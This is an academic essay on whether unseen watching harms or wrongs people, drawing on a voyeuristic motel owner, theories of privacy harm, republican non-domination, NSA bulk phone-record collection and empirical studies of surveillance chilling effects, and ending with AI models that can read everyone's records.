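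The telescope case differs from the motel in more than its lack of consequences, because the inventor has no dealings with the creatures and has promised them nothing, whereas Foos took money for a bedroom. Tunick compares a robber who reads a stolen diary with a spouse who reads it while the writer is out. Both may do wrong, but only the spouse also betrays the writer's trust. An innkeeper is closer to the spouse, since he has access to guests' rooms only because they rely on him. Draeger (2011) argues similarly in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong* that voyeurism remains troubling without harm or deceit, because people can use social conventions to show disrespect. That would explain why a look through a ceiling grate can insult someone when a glance across a swimming pool does not.

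A more radical challenge denies that there is any moral right to privacy for the watcher to violate. In *The Impossibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, Persson and Savulescu (2022) define such a right as one against outsiders acquiring information that a person reserves for themselves and a chosen few. They distinguish acquiring information from how it is obtained and used. Climbing into an attic and blackmailing someone are actions, but acquiring information is a state that happens to a person, like an emotion, since anyone with working eyes takes in what is in front of them. They argue that because rights impose duties, and duties apply only to what people can do voluntarily, nobody can have a duty not to come to know something.

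Persson and Savulescu test the idea of a right to privacy against the example of God, who Christians commonly believe knows everything about everyone and is morally perfect. If people had such a right, an all-knowing being would violate it as thoroughly as possible and could not be perfect. Yet believers do not accuse God of this. Persson and Savulescu explain that God obtains and uses knowledge in ways that are beyond reproach, and that morality restricts only how knowledge is obtained and used. They consider the argument close to conclusive.

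Persson and Savulescu can still condemn Foos. In a dispute with the philosopher Björn Lundgren, they discuss a pedestrian who comes across someone lying naked in the street. The first glimpse is innocent, but staring is not, because continuing to look is an act that may well violate a right even though the knowledge gained does not. Foos stared for years, but it is unclear which right he violated. Persson and Savulescu assume that people have rights over their bodies and property, and offer no general guide to which means are unacceptable. Foos touched nobody and sat in his own attic, although the guests' rental of the rooms may give them some claim. The most natural reason to call his looking a wrongful means is that the guests were entitled not to have him look, which most people would call a right to privacy. The God example also leaves out the deception Benn objected to, since believers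 know that God sees them.

I think the case that Foos wronged his guests is considerably stronger than the case that he harmed them. He deceived them about the room they had paid for, so they had a complaint against him on the first night. Whether he also made their lives worse depends on which theory of welfare is correct, and the motel case can't settle that.

### Which harms count as privacy harms

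The difference matters in court because US judges often refuse compensation unless a plaintiff can show actual harm. Calo sorts nearly all privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted perception of observation, such as the anxiety or embarrassment people feel when they believe someone is watching them. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against them, as in identity theft. He compares the two to assault, the fear of unwanted contact, and battery, the contact itself.

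Subjective harm requires a belief about being watched, but not an actual watcher. Calo cites a study in which shoppers buying embarrassing products felt measurably more uncomfortable when a dummy camera pointed at the till. On his account, even a paranoid person's delusion of being under surveillance counts as a privacy harm, although no privacy violation has occurred. Conversely, an undiscovered Peeping Tom commits a violation but causes no harm. In *De May v. Roberts*, an 1881 case, a woman gave birth in front of a man she took for the doctor's assistant. The court let her recover damages, and on Calo's account her harm began when she later learned that the man was only an acquaintance of the doctor.

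Calo estimates the size of a subjective harm by multiplying how much people dislike the observation by how extensive it is. Someone might rate their dislike of a street camera at only 2 out of 10, but a city-wide network that stores its footage could score 10 for extent, so the harm would be large. A guest who suspects nothing feels no dislike, so the subjective harm is zero however many hours Foos spends in the attic.

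The real Foos may still fall under Calo's second category. It includes negative judgments, such as the low opinion a neighbour forms from gossip, because these are external to the person judged. The New Republic describes Foos growing steadily more misanthropic as he watched hundreds of people. If he wrote contemptuously about a guest because of what he saw her do in bed, he used information about her against her, at least in this thin sense. Calo's example of a harmless snooper, by contrast, is an employee who looks at a record and forms no judgment. It is hard to see how an opinion kept private makes anyone worse off, which may be a reason to doubt that part of Calo's definition.

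Citron and Solove (2022) offered US courts a much wider list, with seven types of privacy harm: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Their examples range from stalkers who find and kill their victims to data that employers use to discriminate. The most relevant type for the motel is autonomy harms, which include coercion, manipulation, chilling effects, failure to inform people, thwarted expectations and lack of control. Foos's guests suffered the last three without knowing it, so Citron and Solove could say that he harmed them.

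The longer list covers more of what people complain about, but it also broadens the meaning of "harm". Benn described thwarting someone's expectations without their knowledge as a failure of respect, and listing it as a harm does not show that the person is worse off. Calo objected that Solove's earlier taxonomy, because it was built from family resemblances, gives no way to deny that something belongs on it. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) argues that people experience privacy harms very differently from how typologies based on US law classify them.

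### Replacing the watcher with software

Suppose Foos had put a camera behind each grate and used a program to monitor the footage. If no person ever looked at it, would the guests still have lost their privacy?

The answer depends partly on what privacy is. On an access account, people lose privacy only when someone sees or learns something about them, while on a control account, they have privacy when they decide who does. The two accounts differ about the nights when Foos stayed out of the attic. Nobody saw the guests in the twelve rooms, so on an access account they kept their privacy. On a control account they had already lost it, because Foos decided whether he would watch them. Both accounts have awkward implications. An access account implies that a spyhole over the bed takes away no privacy until someone uses it, and a control account implies that people who choose to tell everyone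 everything keep their privacy.

Several legal scholars whom Calo discusses hold that a machine cannot invade privacy. For Posner, privacy is invaded only if information reaches a "sentient being". Eric Goldman argues that data mining has no adverse consequence if the results are never shown to a human. Orin Kerr proposes that under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the US government, computer processing should count as a search only when it exposes something to a person. Richard Parker defines privacy as control over who can sense us, but he still requires an observer, since he treats the collection of data as only a threat to privacy.

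Calo replies that software can use information against people without anyone reading it. He imagines police asking a psychologist for her notes on patients and promising that no officer will read them. Instead, a program will search the notes for mentions of marijuana and automatically send a ticket to the address on file. It would be absurd to tell the patients that their privacy was safe. A milder example is Gmail, which at the time scanned emails to choose advertisements. If someone emailed a Gmail user to offer a bicycle for sale, Google might have used the message to advertise competing bicycles beside it.

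Some of the real cases that Calo takes from Citron's earlier work involve errors, such as data-matching programs that wrongly put travellers on the No Fly list. A perfect system would spare those travellers, but it would catch more of the psychologist's patients, whose notes correctly say that they smoked marijuana.

Accuracy matters much more when software looks for one thing and reveals nothing else. In *United States v. Place* and *Illinois v. Caballes*, the US Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff is not a search because it reveals only the presence of contraband. That reasoning depends on the dog being right. Justice David Souter objected in *Caballes* that real dogs make mistakes, and that a false alert lets an officer search an innocent person's car. This objection would not apply to a perfect detector.

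Tunick considers a device that police can point at people from a distance and that reacts only to an illegal substance. Innocent people would never know about the scan or be affected by it, and guilty people have no right to the substance. He still thinks the people scanned lose something of value. One explanation he discusses comes from the law professor Scott Sundby, who argues that searching citizens without grounds shows that the government does not trust them, and may erode their trust in the government. This is plausible for a general policy that people know about, but less convincing for a single secret scan that leaves no record. I think any remaining harm from such a scan is small.

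Four variations show how far the accounts diverge. The access account here is the version that requires a human observer.

| Case | Harm, according to Calo | Privacy lost on an access account? | Privacy lost on a control account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foos watches, forms no judgment and tells nobody | None | Yes | Yes |
| The grate is in place, but Foos is away | None | No | Yes |
| A guest mistakes an ordinary vent for a spyhole | Subjective | No | No |
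| Software scans therapy notes and sends tickets | Objective | No | Yes |

The requirement of a human observer was easier to defend when software only matched keywords. *Beyond the Legal Lens* notes that AI models can now infer sensitive facts about people, such as where they are. A program that watched the motel rooms could write a journal much like Foos's, describing each couple and guessing at the state of their marriage. Benn's argument would still apply, because the guests would be just as mistaken about their situation, but Pressly's might not, because it is unclear whether a program sees anyone as anything. If the program kept its journal, Foos could become a human observer at any time by reading it.

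Deleting the record immediately would remove that possibility for past nights. Police in London do this with faces that match nobody on a watchlist. But even if the camera kept nothing, Foos could still change its settings the next day. The legal scholar Andrew Roberts defends a republican account of privacy, on which this power over the guests is objectionable whether or not Foos ever uses it.

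## The kind master: power that is never used

The republican objection to Foos's power over his guests comes from an old argument about slavery. Imagine a slave whose master is fond of him and lets him go out when he wants, say what he thinks and keep what he earns. The master has never punished him and has no wish to, though the law would let her. Republicans say that he is unfree however well she treats him, while anyone who counts only actual interference as a loss of freedom has to say that he is free, or nearly so.

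Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the view to Rome, where *dominatio* meant the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. A free person could act as they wished within a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wanted, because the law protected them.

### Open doors and a doorkeeper

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern account of freedom as non-interference, or negative liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains that this freedom depends on what other people would let you do, including things you don't want to do. A slave who has learned to want only what his master allows is therefore still unfree, because his master would stop him if he wanted anything else. But the kind master would let her slave do anything he might want, so this account doesn't count him as unfree.

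Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, extends Berlin's argument against Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that people are unfree only when something blocks what they want to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by coming to enjoy prison, and concluded that every door must be open, including those a person has no wish to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut them at will, because a slave can no more become free by keeping the doorkeeper in a good mood than a prisoner can by adjusting his wishes.

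The comparison isn't conclusive. A defender of non-interference will say the crucial difference is that the slave can leave the house, whereas a prisoner who enjoys his cell still can't leave it. Pettit accepts that Berlin's theory fits the ordinary meaning of "freedom" well enough. He prefers his own because it demands more of institutions.

The historian Quentin Skinner, whose studies of earlier political writers did much to revive the theory, agrees that the slave is unfree. Skinner describes freedom as the absence of arbitrary power, and Pettit (2002), in *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, suggested a small amendment that would make his definition and Skinner's equivalent. Kramer (2010), a critic of both men, writes in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* that they emphasise how background intimidation can make actual force unnecessary. The slave knows what his master could do to him, so he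 has a reason to be careful around her that a free man lacks.

### What counts as domination

Under the definition in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019), you are free in a single choice roughly to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice.

Interference includes deception and credible threats as well as blocking or penalising an option. An offer that a person can refuse does not count, because it leaves their existing options unchanged. By this definition Foos arguably did interfere with his guests, since he misled them about the rooms they were choosing.

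The ability has to exist now, and its holder has to know about it, but the person subject to it need not know. Pettit says that people who later discover that someone had such power over them discover that they were not fully free at the time. Only an agent can dominate, meaning a person or an organised group such as a company or a state. Poverty and illness cannot dominate because they have no will, but they make people easier to dominate.

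Republicans are mainly concerned with what they call basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a particular society and that everyone can make at the same time, such as speaking, practising a religion, moving house or changing jobs. A host who picks the evening's film has power over his guests' choices, but does not threaten their basic liberties.

The remaining condition is that the person affected does not control the power. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives an example of interference without domination. A man who wants to drink less hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on terms he set. If she made him wait because she had decided it was good for him, she would dominate him, although he would wait just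 as long.

Pettit used to call dominating power "arbitrary". McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, explains that power was non-arbitrary in this sense if it had to track the interests of the people subject to it. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", but both words describe the power itself rather than the quality of particular decisions. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is unchecked, from a power of arbitrary interference, which suggests groundless or unjustified decisions. A master who always decided wisely and on perfect information would still hold arbitrary power. Better prediction can therefore eliminate arbitrary decisions without placing any check on the power to make them.

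### How law and contestation check power

A husband in nineteenth-century England might be as kind as the slave's master, but the law still gave him power over his wife. A law that lets her divorce him changes her position even if his character stays the same. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make people immune just by being present. Some laws protect people directly, for example by punishing violence, and others let people protect themselves by suing or joining a union.

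No law can rule out interference completely, so the theory needs a standard for how much protection is enough. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the others' power to interfere. Because the test depends on reasons rather than feelings, a timid person may pass and still feel afraid, while a slave fails however brave he is. The kind master's slave fails because he has good reason to keep her pleased. People can pass despite differences in wealth, as long as the rich cannot use their money to dominate the poor. The standard is loose, and Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, finds the republican requirement of protection too vague for a definite verdict on whether anyone could be free in this sense.

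The state that enforces these laws also interferes with people by taxing and imprisoning them. Pettit answers that its power does not dominate citizens who share equally in controlling it. Constitutional rights and independent courts limit what officials can do, and elections decide who holds the main offices. Between elections, people can contest decisions in court, in the media and through street protests.

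Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for this control. Suppose the government builds a prison next to someone's house. The system passes if she has good reason to blame bad luck rather than officials who were hostile or indifferent to her, because the system was as responsive to her as to anyone else. Simpson doubts that one citizen's tiny share of influence amounts to control, and doesn't see how making the shares equal would help. Pettit's reply has to rest on the whole arrangement, including entrenched rights that protect people who are outvoted.

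Contestation in this sense goes beyond correcting mistakes. The company in the mulching satire let people object that it had misclassified them, but gave them no way to challenge its power to mulch. Even a review board that could overrule the company would not free anyone if the company could abolish the board at will, because people would then depend on the company's willingness to keep it.

### Is unused power only a small risk?

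Kramer and his fellow philosopher Ian Carter think negative liberty can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without being redefined. According to Kramer, overall freedom depends on which actions a person can perform in combination. A slave may be able to insult his master or go to market, but not to insult her and then go to market, because she would lock him up. Domination removes many such combinations, even if nobody has yet used force. If her reaction is uncertain, each combination counts in proportion to the probability that it is available.

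Suppose a man decides each evening whether to go out or stay in. Over seven evenings he has 2⁷ = 128 possible weeks. A strict master lets him out once and then locks him in for the rest of the week. He can go out on any one evening but never on two, which leaves seven possible weeks with an evening out and one with none, or 8 in total. A kind master has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting the strict rule in a given week, so the expected number of weeks open to her slave is

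0.999 × 128 + 0.001 × 8 = 127.88.

The table compares the slave with a free woman who faces a 1 in 500 risk that a criminal will confine her in the same way. It also shows what happens if he reduces his risk through flattery.

| | Chance of confinement under the strict rule | Expected weeks available | Share of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave with a strict master | Certain | 8 | 6.25% |
| Free woman in a dangerous town | 1 in 500 | 127.76 | 99.81% |
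| Slave with a kind master | 1 in 1,000 | 127.88 | 99.91% |
| Slave who flatters the kind master | 1 in 10,000 | 127.99 | 99.99% |

On this measure the slave is freer than the free woman, and flattery makes him freer still. Republicans think both results are wrong. A criminal who interfered with the woman would be breaking the law, and she could call the police. The slave has nobody to call, and he can go out in the evening only because his master permits it. Pettit argues that people in the slave's position have two separate grounds for concern. One is the probability of interference, and the other is being under someone's power, which remains however small that probability becomes.

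Carter and Kramer could reply that the example is too crude. A slave who needs his master's favour can't also be rude to her, and a fuller count of his options would include this loss. Small risks also add up. A weekly risk of 1 in 1,000 gives the slave about a 93% chance of at least one strict week over fifty years. Carter treats the link between power and unfreedom as empirical, and in most real cases the link is close, since few masters have been so reliably kind.

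*How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) suggests that the liberal and republican definitions may lead to equivalent judgements, either because domination reduces to a loss of options or because the two usually occur together. But as Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that their approach makes interference with the slave a matter of probability and contingent fact. The choice between the theories therefore matters most when the probability of interference is close to zero, as with a powerful system whose owner everyone can trust.

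Lovett and Pettit deny that republicans ignore probability. They accept that a slave may be better off with a kind master than with a cruel one. They also want protections that make interference as unlikely as possible if the powerful person turns hostile, however improbable that change is.

### The general with the missiles

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought this demand for protection against unlikely changes of mind led to absurd results. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses his example of an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. The general never fired them, and Gaus knew nothing about him. Gaus grants that he was a little less secure than he thought, but finds it counterintuitive that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

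Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon reply that domination requires a social relationship in which people take each other's likely actions into account. Nobody took the general into account, so on this view he dominated nobody. But the motel guests did not take Foos into account as a watcher either, so this reply risks excusing any power its holder keeps hidden. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* rejects the reply and accepts that the general dominated everyone his missiles could reach. It treats such cases as a sign of deficient institutions, since only the general's own inclinations held him back.

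Pettit limits which remote threats count. A power someone already has, such as the general's, matters however unlikely they are to use it. A power someone might acquire matters only in proportion to how likely they are to acquire it, so a collector who might one day buy a missile hardly counts.

This keeps the theory from implying that domination is everywhere, but Gaus can still say that "less secure" adequately describes his loss. The best republican answer is probably that the phrase leaves out who was responsible for the danger. An asteroid with the same chance of killing Gaus would make him equally insecure without giving anyone power over him.

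### Could any crowd dominate anyone?

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom could overpower him alone, though any two could together. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave depends on both kind masters refusing to help the third. If all three are kind, two would have to turn against him instead of one, but he still depends on their goodwill, and republicans say that goodwill cannot make anyone free. The same reasoning applies to anyone whose neighbors could overpower them by acting together.

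Simpson also considers a Dalit, a member of a caste once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that everyone in his village has since sincerely rejected the caste system, and he now draws water without thinking of danger. He seems free, yet only his neighbours' beliefs have changed. It is hard to see how that change could free him if a slave is not freed by his master's change of heart.

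Republicans can't simply deny that unorganised groups have power, because they rely on citizens being able to resist a bad government together. According to Simpson, citizens who can do that can also turn on any one of them.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the power to interfere only if its members could use it as things stand. Suppose two people who live beside a park would each like to attack a jogger, but could only do it together. They would need a plan, and each would have to know what the other wanted, which is risky even to ask in a decent society. Until they meet these conditions, they might come to dominate her but do not yet. By contrast, white customers in a café in the American South of the early twentieth century dominated a Black visitor, even if nobody said a word, if they all knew that the others would back any one of them who ordered the visitor out.

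Pettit makes a similar reply about the electorate. Citizens have ready-made plans for voting, going to court and protesting against the government, but none for attacking a particular person. Similarly, drivers coordinate to avoid collisions, but this doesn't enable them to coordinate an attack on cyclists.

These replies defeat the claim that every possible crowd dominates everyone. They are less reassuring about a legislative majority, which does have a ready procedure for passing laws against an unpopular minority. The minority's protection then depends largely on whether entrenched rights would hold. The replies also leave some role for virtue, since the would-be attackers in the park stay isolated because most of their neighbours have beliefs that would lead them to refuse to help. Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, and Pettit grants that law cannot secure freedom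 unless people are brave and cooperative enough to use the law. But goodwill spread across a village still differs from the goodwill of one master, because a villager who turned violent would have to face the others, while nobody can overrule the master.

### Power or rank?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery. In a 2023 book, he argues that the basic complaint is subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit summarises it, one person can rank below another because of a difference in power or in unearned regard. The stronger person may use or welcome the advantage, or the weaker may submit to it, for instance by feeling grateful that the other does not use it. The inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, easy to escape or limited to a small part of life.

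This theory avoids the two previous objections, because nobody ranks below a general they have never heard of or a crowd that has not formed. Kolodny holds that only individual people can rank above others, so a state or company cannot subordinate anyone, though the officials who act for it can.

Pettit answers that domination and subordination are both real complaints, and that words like "master" and "servitude" refer first to power and only then to rank. His main argument is that the two theories have different implications for the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife Nora under the law and culture of the time. If subordination were the whole problem, Pettit argues, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning, or Nora could solve it by refusing to defer to him. The law could stay the same, and Nora would be partly to blame if she went on deferring.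 If the problem is domination, Torvald must lose his power over her.

This is a little unfair to Kolodny. On Pettit's own summary, Nora's gratitude for Torvald's restraint could be enough to subordinate her, so his good intentions alone would not solve the problem. But Pettit is more convincing about hidden power. On Kolodny's theory, subordination requires the weaker person to notice the other's power, and the motel guests noticed nothing. A company that secretly held power over its customers would not subordinate them either. Kolodny's theory is more useful for open contempt and for differences in status that give nobody the power to interfere.

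### When the master owns a capable system

Skinner and Roberts have applied the theory to surveillance, other writers to online platforms, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow to a benevolent superintelligence. It applies to technology because a system can give its owner a new power to interfere or make an existing one easier to use. Pettit argues that how far one person dominates another depends partly on how difficult and dangerous it is to interfere. An employer might be legally free to dismiss staff for their political opinions but have no idea what those opinions are. Software that correctly identified every employee's opinions would greatly increase the employer's power, even if the employer never dismissed anyone. Removing the software's errors would therefore make the domination worse.

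Group fairness would not help the staff either. If the software identified critics equally well in every group, all employees would be equally exposed to the employer's power. Republicans want people to be equally secure against that power.

A long record of good conduct is evidence that an owner is unlikely to interfere, and a sensible reason to prefer that owner to another. But it does not make people free, since the kind master has such a record too. Their freedom depends on whether someone else can stop the owner or change what the system does without the owner's permission, and whether the people affected can get them to act. An ethics board that the company appoints and can dissolve fails this test because it effectively needs the company's permission to act. A court, regulator or union with its own legal powers might pass, as long as it is itself accountable.

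Such checks have a drawback, especially when the system is very good. A court that can overrule an error-free system will sometimes do so, and some people will be worse off as a result. Republicans have to accept this, because a court that could intervene only when the owner agreed would leave the owner's power unchecked.

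## Bulk collection by the US National Security Agency

From 2006 a court supervised the US National Security Agency (NSA) as it collected Americans' phone records. But the court met in secret and heard only the government's side, so the people whose records were collected had no way to get it to act. They learned of the programme in June 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many secret documents. The Guardian first published an order from this court requiring a division of the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls every day. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Other documents described PRISM, a programme that obtained emails, chats and files from nine internet companies, including Google and Facebook. They also described the copying of traffic from the cables that carry the internet.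 These programmes targeted foreigners abroad but also took in messages from Americans who communicated with them.

NSA analysts looked at only a small part of the phone records. They started each search from a number they linked to terrorism, and the agency said it had used fewer than 300 such numbers in 2012. But analysts could follow contacts for three steps, so a single search could reach many numbers. In its 2014 report on the programme, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, gave the example of a chain in which everyone has 75 new contacts. The search would reach 75 numbers at the first step, 5,625 at the second and 421,875 at the third. The Board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the US. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015,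 but PRISM continued.

A Verizon customer's records could sit in the database for years without anyone opening them, which raises the question of whether the collection alone harmed her. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, four months before the disclosures, the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a related law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. Some had paid to meet contacts in person instead of phoning them, but the court treated this cost as self-inflicted. After the disclosures, the American Civil Liberties Union could point to the Verizon order, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let it sue over the collection itself, whether or not anyone had read its records.

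Perfect accuracy and fairness would not remove the harm of bulk collection, because the database would still hold the records of customers who were not planning attacks. If analysts opened only the records of people who were, they would never wrongly suspect anyone else. The order covered all customers alike, so no group could complain of unequal treatment.

### Records nobody opened

The legal scholar Daniel Solove disputes the usual defence of such programmes, that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. In *‘I've Got Nothing to Hide’ and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (2007), published six years before the disclosures, he argues that this defence wrongly assumes privacy is about concealing bad things. He compares government databases less to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* than to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man cannot find out why the authorities have arrested him.

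Solove describes several problems that arise even when no one has a guilty secret. One is aggregation, or combining facts that reveal little separately. Someone who buys a book about cancer may have a sick friend, but someone who buys the book and a wig is probably having chemotherapy. Another is exclusion, when an agency keeps people from knowing what information it has about them and from having a say in how the agency uses it. A third is secondary use, when information is used for a purpose unrelated to the one people gave it for, as when the NSA searches records that Verizon kept for billing.

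Errors account for part of this, since one reason to let people see their files is so that they can correct them. But aggregation reveals more as the inferences improve, and secondary use does not depend on mistakes. For the customer whose records nobody opened, Solove mostly identifies a danger, since nobody has combined her call records with other data. Verizon did pass on her records without telling her, which looks more like a wrong than a setback to her life. On Calo's account, she has suffered no privacy harm, because she did not feel watched and nobody used the information against her.

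In an interview with Richard Marshall, Quentin Skinner argues that someone who reads your emails without your knowledge violates your liberty as well as your privacy. He thinks someone who merely has the power to read them also violates your liberty, even if they promise to use that power only for the common good. When William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that people who had done nothing wrong had nothing to fear, Skinner thought Hague had missed the point. In Skinner's view, freedom requires assurance that nobody could interfere, which no one under surveillance has.

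Skinner says at one point that only the absence of surveillance can guarantee freedom. Republican theory does not require this, since a power that people control does not dominate them. He later accepts that security may require some surveillance, provided that people know in advance which activities the state watches, why, and what penalties they may face, and that the agencies answer to Parliament as well as to the executive. The NSA's phone programme clearly failed the first condition. Some members of Congress knew about it but could not tell their voters, so voters could not hold anyone to account.

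Andrew Roberts (2015) develops the republican argument further in *A republican account of the value of privacy*. He distinguishes cases by whether people know they have lost privacy and whether anyone then interferes with them. He argues that the idea of domination explains the value of privacy in all of these cases. The table applies his distinctions to a reporter.

| Situation | Example | Less free on a non-interference view? | Less free on a republican view? |
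|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy lost, with later interference | An agency reads the reporter's call records and has her dismissed | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy lost knowingly, without interference | She learns that the agency holds her records, but it never opens them | Only through the risk of interference, or if fear limits what she does | Yes |
| Privacy lost unknowingly, without interference | The agency holds her records, and she has no idea | Only through the risk of interference | Yes |

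The Verizon customer lost her privacy without knowing it. In June 2013 she found out, though nothing in the database had changed.

Some liberals explain the harm of surveillance without appealing to domination. In *How to be free when the state is watching?*, Horňanová (2024) draws on the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who held that people create love and friendship partly by choosing what to tell each person. She argues that mass surveillance takes away this choice and so obstructs these relationships. This is hard to believe of the NSA's collection, since people evidently kept making friends during the years it was secret. A man who told only his sister that he was ill had still confided in her alone, even if a government server held a record of the call.

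Horňanová concludes that republican theory explains mass surveillance better, because on that theory a state's capacity to watch people can make them unfree even if it never watches them. Pettit's distinction between a power someone already has and one they might acquire limits this claim. Without it, the claim would apply to almost any rich country, since most could build such a system. A government that would first have to pass a law and install equipment has much less power over its citizens than an agency with years of their records on its servers. Even so, the agency's power over the Verizon customer does not show that her life went any worse.

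### The inspector's tower

Surveillance that people know about can also change how they behave. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison around this effect in the 1780s. In his panopticon, the cells form a ring around a central tower, and blinds keep the prisoners from seeing whether the inspector is looking at them, or is there at all. Each prisoner therefore has a reason to behave as if the inspector were always watching. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, who revived interest in the design in the 1970s, emphasised that the prisoners come to enforce the rules on themselves.

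Suppose an inspector can watch only one of 100 cells at a time and chooses it at random. A prisoner who briefly breaks a rule has a 1% chance of getting caught, so he has reason to obey if the punishment is more than 100 times as bad for him as breaking the rule is good. The same is true in every cell, so the inspector controls 100 prisoners with the labour of watching one.

The mechanism works only on prisoners who know about the tower. The NSA's secret programmes could not have had this effect on people who had never heard of them, and the agency had no reason to want it, since it hoped its targets would talk freely. The effect became possible once the programmes were disclosed. Even then, the comparison with a prison is loose. Prisoners know the rules and have seen others punished, but internet users did not know which words might attract attention or what would follow. Skinner thinks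 this uncertainty makes people likely to censor themselves. It could also lead them to ignore the surveillance, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

### Measuring the chilling effect

Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose them from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared monthly views before and after June 2013, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by about 20%, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of articles on other subjects did not show the same change.

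This is suggestive, but Penney could not control which readers heard about the NSA. News also affects interest in terrorism, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have made traffic unusually high in the months just before the disclosures. Page counts cannot show why people stayed away, or whether they read about the same subjects elsewhere.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (first posted in 2014) uses Google Trends data on 282 search terms from the US and ten other countries. People rated how likely each term was to embarrass a user or cause trouble with the government. In the US, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause such trouble fell by about two points on Google's 100-point index. In the other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms. Comparing sensitive terms with ordinary ones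 makes a general change in search habits a less likely explanation. But the fall was small, and the index measures relative popularity rather than the number of searches. Someone who switched to a more private search engine would also appear to have stopped searching.

Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, randomly chose some of 255 participants to read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity. All of them then saw an invented Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State and said how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or otherwise express their views. The reminder reduced willingness to speak mainly among people who thought most others disagreed with them and who believed the surveillance was justified. Random assignment makes the cause clearer than in the traffic studies. However, participants only said what they would do, and an effect that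 depends on two beliefs needs confirmation in a larger sample.

In *Big brother* (2024), Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert looked for an effect of surveillance that people do not consciously control. They showed a face to one of a participant's eyes while flashing patterns at the other, which keeps the face out of awareness for a time. The 24 participants who knew cameras were filming them noticed the faces almost a second sooner than the 30 in the control group. A further experiment with 42 people gave evidence that participants were not just trying to please the researchers. The samples were small, though, and a camera in a laboratory is much harder to ignore than a distant database. Noticing faces sooner may suggest that surveillance puts people on alert, but it is not a harm in itself.

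Other research found weaker reactions. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) analysed search and browsing data and found that interest in privacy rose briefly after the disclosures but behaviour hardly changed in the long run. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of 475 US adults, about a third of those who had heard of the programmes said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. Only 13% said they had avoided certain words online.

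The disclosures probably caused a modest fall in reading and searching on sensitive subjects, though it is unclear how long the fall lasted. This is an average, and the effects could have been larger for people with more to lose, such as employees who talk to reporters.

Perfect accuracy might reduce the effect. A student writing an essay on car bombs has less to fear from an agency that never mistakes an essay for a plot, provided she believes it is that accurate. But accuracy would not reassure an employee who really is talking to a reporter, or a man looking up a disease he has. The fall in personally sensitive searches outside the US suggests that fear of false accusation was not the only cause.

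All this evidence concerns surveillance that people know about. An agency could avoid chilling effects entirely by keeping its surveillance secret, and meeting Skinner's demand for openness might well increase them. The arguments of Solove, Skinner and Roberts also apply to secret collection, but they concern what people are entitled to and who has power over them, so traffic data cannot settle whether the arguments are right.

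### When software does the reading

For a long time, most people's records stayed unread because reading them took too much work. The NSA would need about 189,000 analysts, each working 1,800 hours a year, to spend one hour a year on each of 340 million Americans. If software could do the same work for a dollar a person, it would cost $340 million, which a large intelligence agency could easily afford. The agency could then read everyone's records instead of having to start with a few hundred suspicious phone numbers.

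AI models can read messages, connect them with other records and summarise what they find. If an agency ran such a model on everything it held, the claim that it had never opened the Verizon customer's records would no longer make much sense, because a program would have read them and an official could get the results by typing a question. People who think that only a human reader can invade privacy would have to say that the customer had lost no privacy until the official asked. On the republican view, the agency would already have gained power over her, because it could now find something to use against her with almost no effort.

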